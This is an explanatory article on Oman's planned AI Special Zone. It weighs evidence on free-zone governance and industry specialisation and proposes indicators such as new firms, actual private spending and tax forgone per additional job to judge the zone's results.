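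ITU's *Digital innovation profile* (2023), a study by the United Nations telecommunications agency with the ministry, found little foreign investment in Oman's technology industry despite the free zones' tax exemptions. It also found that graduates had too little practical experience, start-ups struggled to raise money for growth, and government contracts usually went to larger companies. Private shared offices were rare because investors did not find the business attractive. That is a concern for Afouq, which plans flexible offices and will have to make them profitable.

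### The case for the new approach

OPAZ answers doubts about zones by saying that Oman now runs them better. The Zones Law replaced separate rules with a common system, and a single authority issues most permits. Officials also want each zone to specialise, so that companies in related industries settle near one another. An AI zone fits this plan better than another general-purpose estate would.

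The evidence for common rules is modest. In a 2024 survey by Oman's statistics centre, 75 per cent of users were satisfied with OPAZ's services, according to Al Sunaidy. The one-stop shop issued 2,509 business licences and 7,114 work permits in 2025, but OPAZ did not report how long applicants waited. The World Bank found no clear link between one-stop shops and growth. But it warned that some of these shops may exist only on paper, so one that works well could still help. The larger gains in Laos after the new agencies arrived are also some evidence for OPAZ's approach.

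The evidence for specialisation is better. UNCTAD notes that many successful zones in East and South-East Asia focused on particular industries, while countries that started later often accepted any business that came. Oman has a promising example in the free zone at Sohar, where a factory that is to make polysilicon for solar panels, at a cost of about RO 500 million, helped to double investment in 2024. In 2025 another investor agreed to make solar cells and panels there, and the first factory could supply the second if both open.

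Oman has not yet specialised in AI to the same degree. In July 2026, OPAZ advertised the Salalah Free Zone for data centres, AI and semiconductors, all of which are also listed for Seeb. It also offered opportunities in chip design and cybersecurity in the industrial cities. A small country has few AI companies to share among so many sites, and companies that settle far apart learn less from one another. OPAZ could strengthen its case by sending large data centres to Salalah and reserving Seeb for research offices and start-ups.

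### How to tell whether the AI Special Zone is working

OPAZ and the ministry have promised performance indicators but have not published them. Useful indicators would distinguish investment the zone has added from investment that has only been announced or moved there from elsewhere.

| Measure | What to count | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | Companies that are new, or new to Oman | Tenants from elsewhere in Muscat |
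| Private spending | Money already spent on buildings, equipment, research and salaries | Pledges and memoranda |
| Skilled Omani jobs | Omanis in technical or senior posts after two years | Recruits who soon leave |
| Sales | Revenue from exports and private customers | Sales between tenants |
| Tax forgone per job | Tax lost, divided by additional jobs | Jobs that existed before the move |

The last measure should count only additional jobs. If a company in the zone makes a profit of RO 2 million and employs 40 people, the government forgoes RO 300,000 in tax a year, or RO 7,500 per job. If 20 of those employees already worked for the company at Knowledge Oasis, the cost is RO 15,000 per additional job. Any top-up tax that the company's group pays in Oman should be subtracted from the tax forgone. The government also needs to track sales, because a start-up without profits costs nothing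 by this measure, however many people it employs, and a zone full of failing companies would appear to cost very little.

The AI zone's results are best judged alongside those of Knowledge Oasis, an older park in Muscat. If the zone reported 500 new jobs while Knowledge Oasis lost 400, Muscat would have gained only 100. The government should therefore publish figures for both sites together, using the same definitions each year.

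A fair test would also take time, but five years of operation should be enough to see whether companies are coming, because the most successful zones in the World Bank study grew fastest in their early years and then slowed. If the first buildings in Seeb opened in 2029, the review would fall in 2034. OPAZ would need to start collecting the data much earlier. It could ask licence applicants where they operate now, how many people they employ and how many of those employees would move to the zone.
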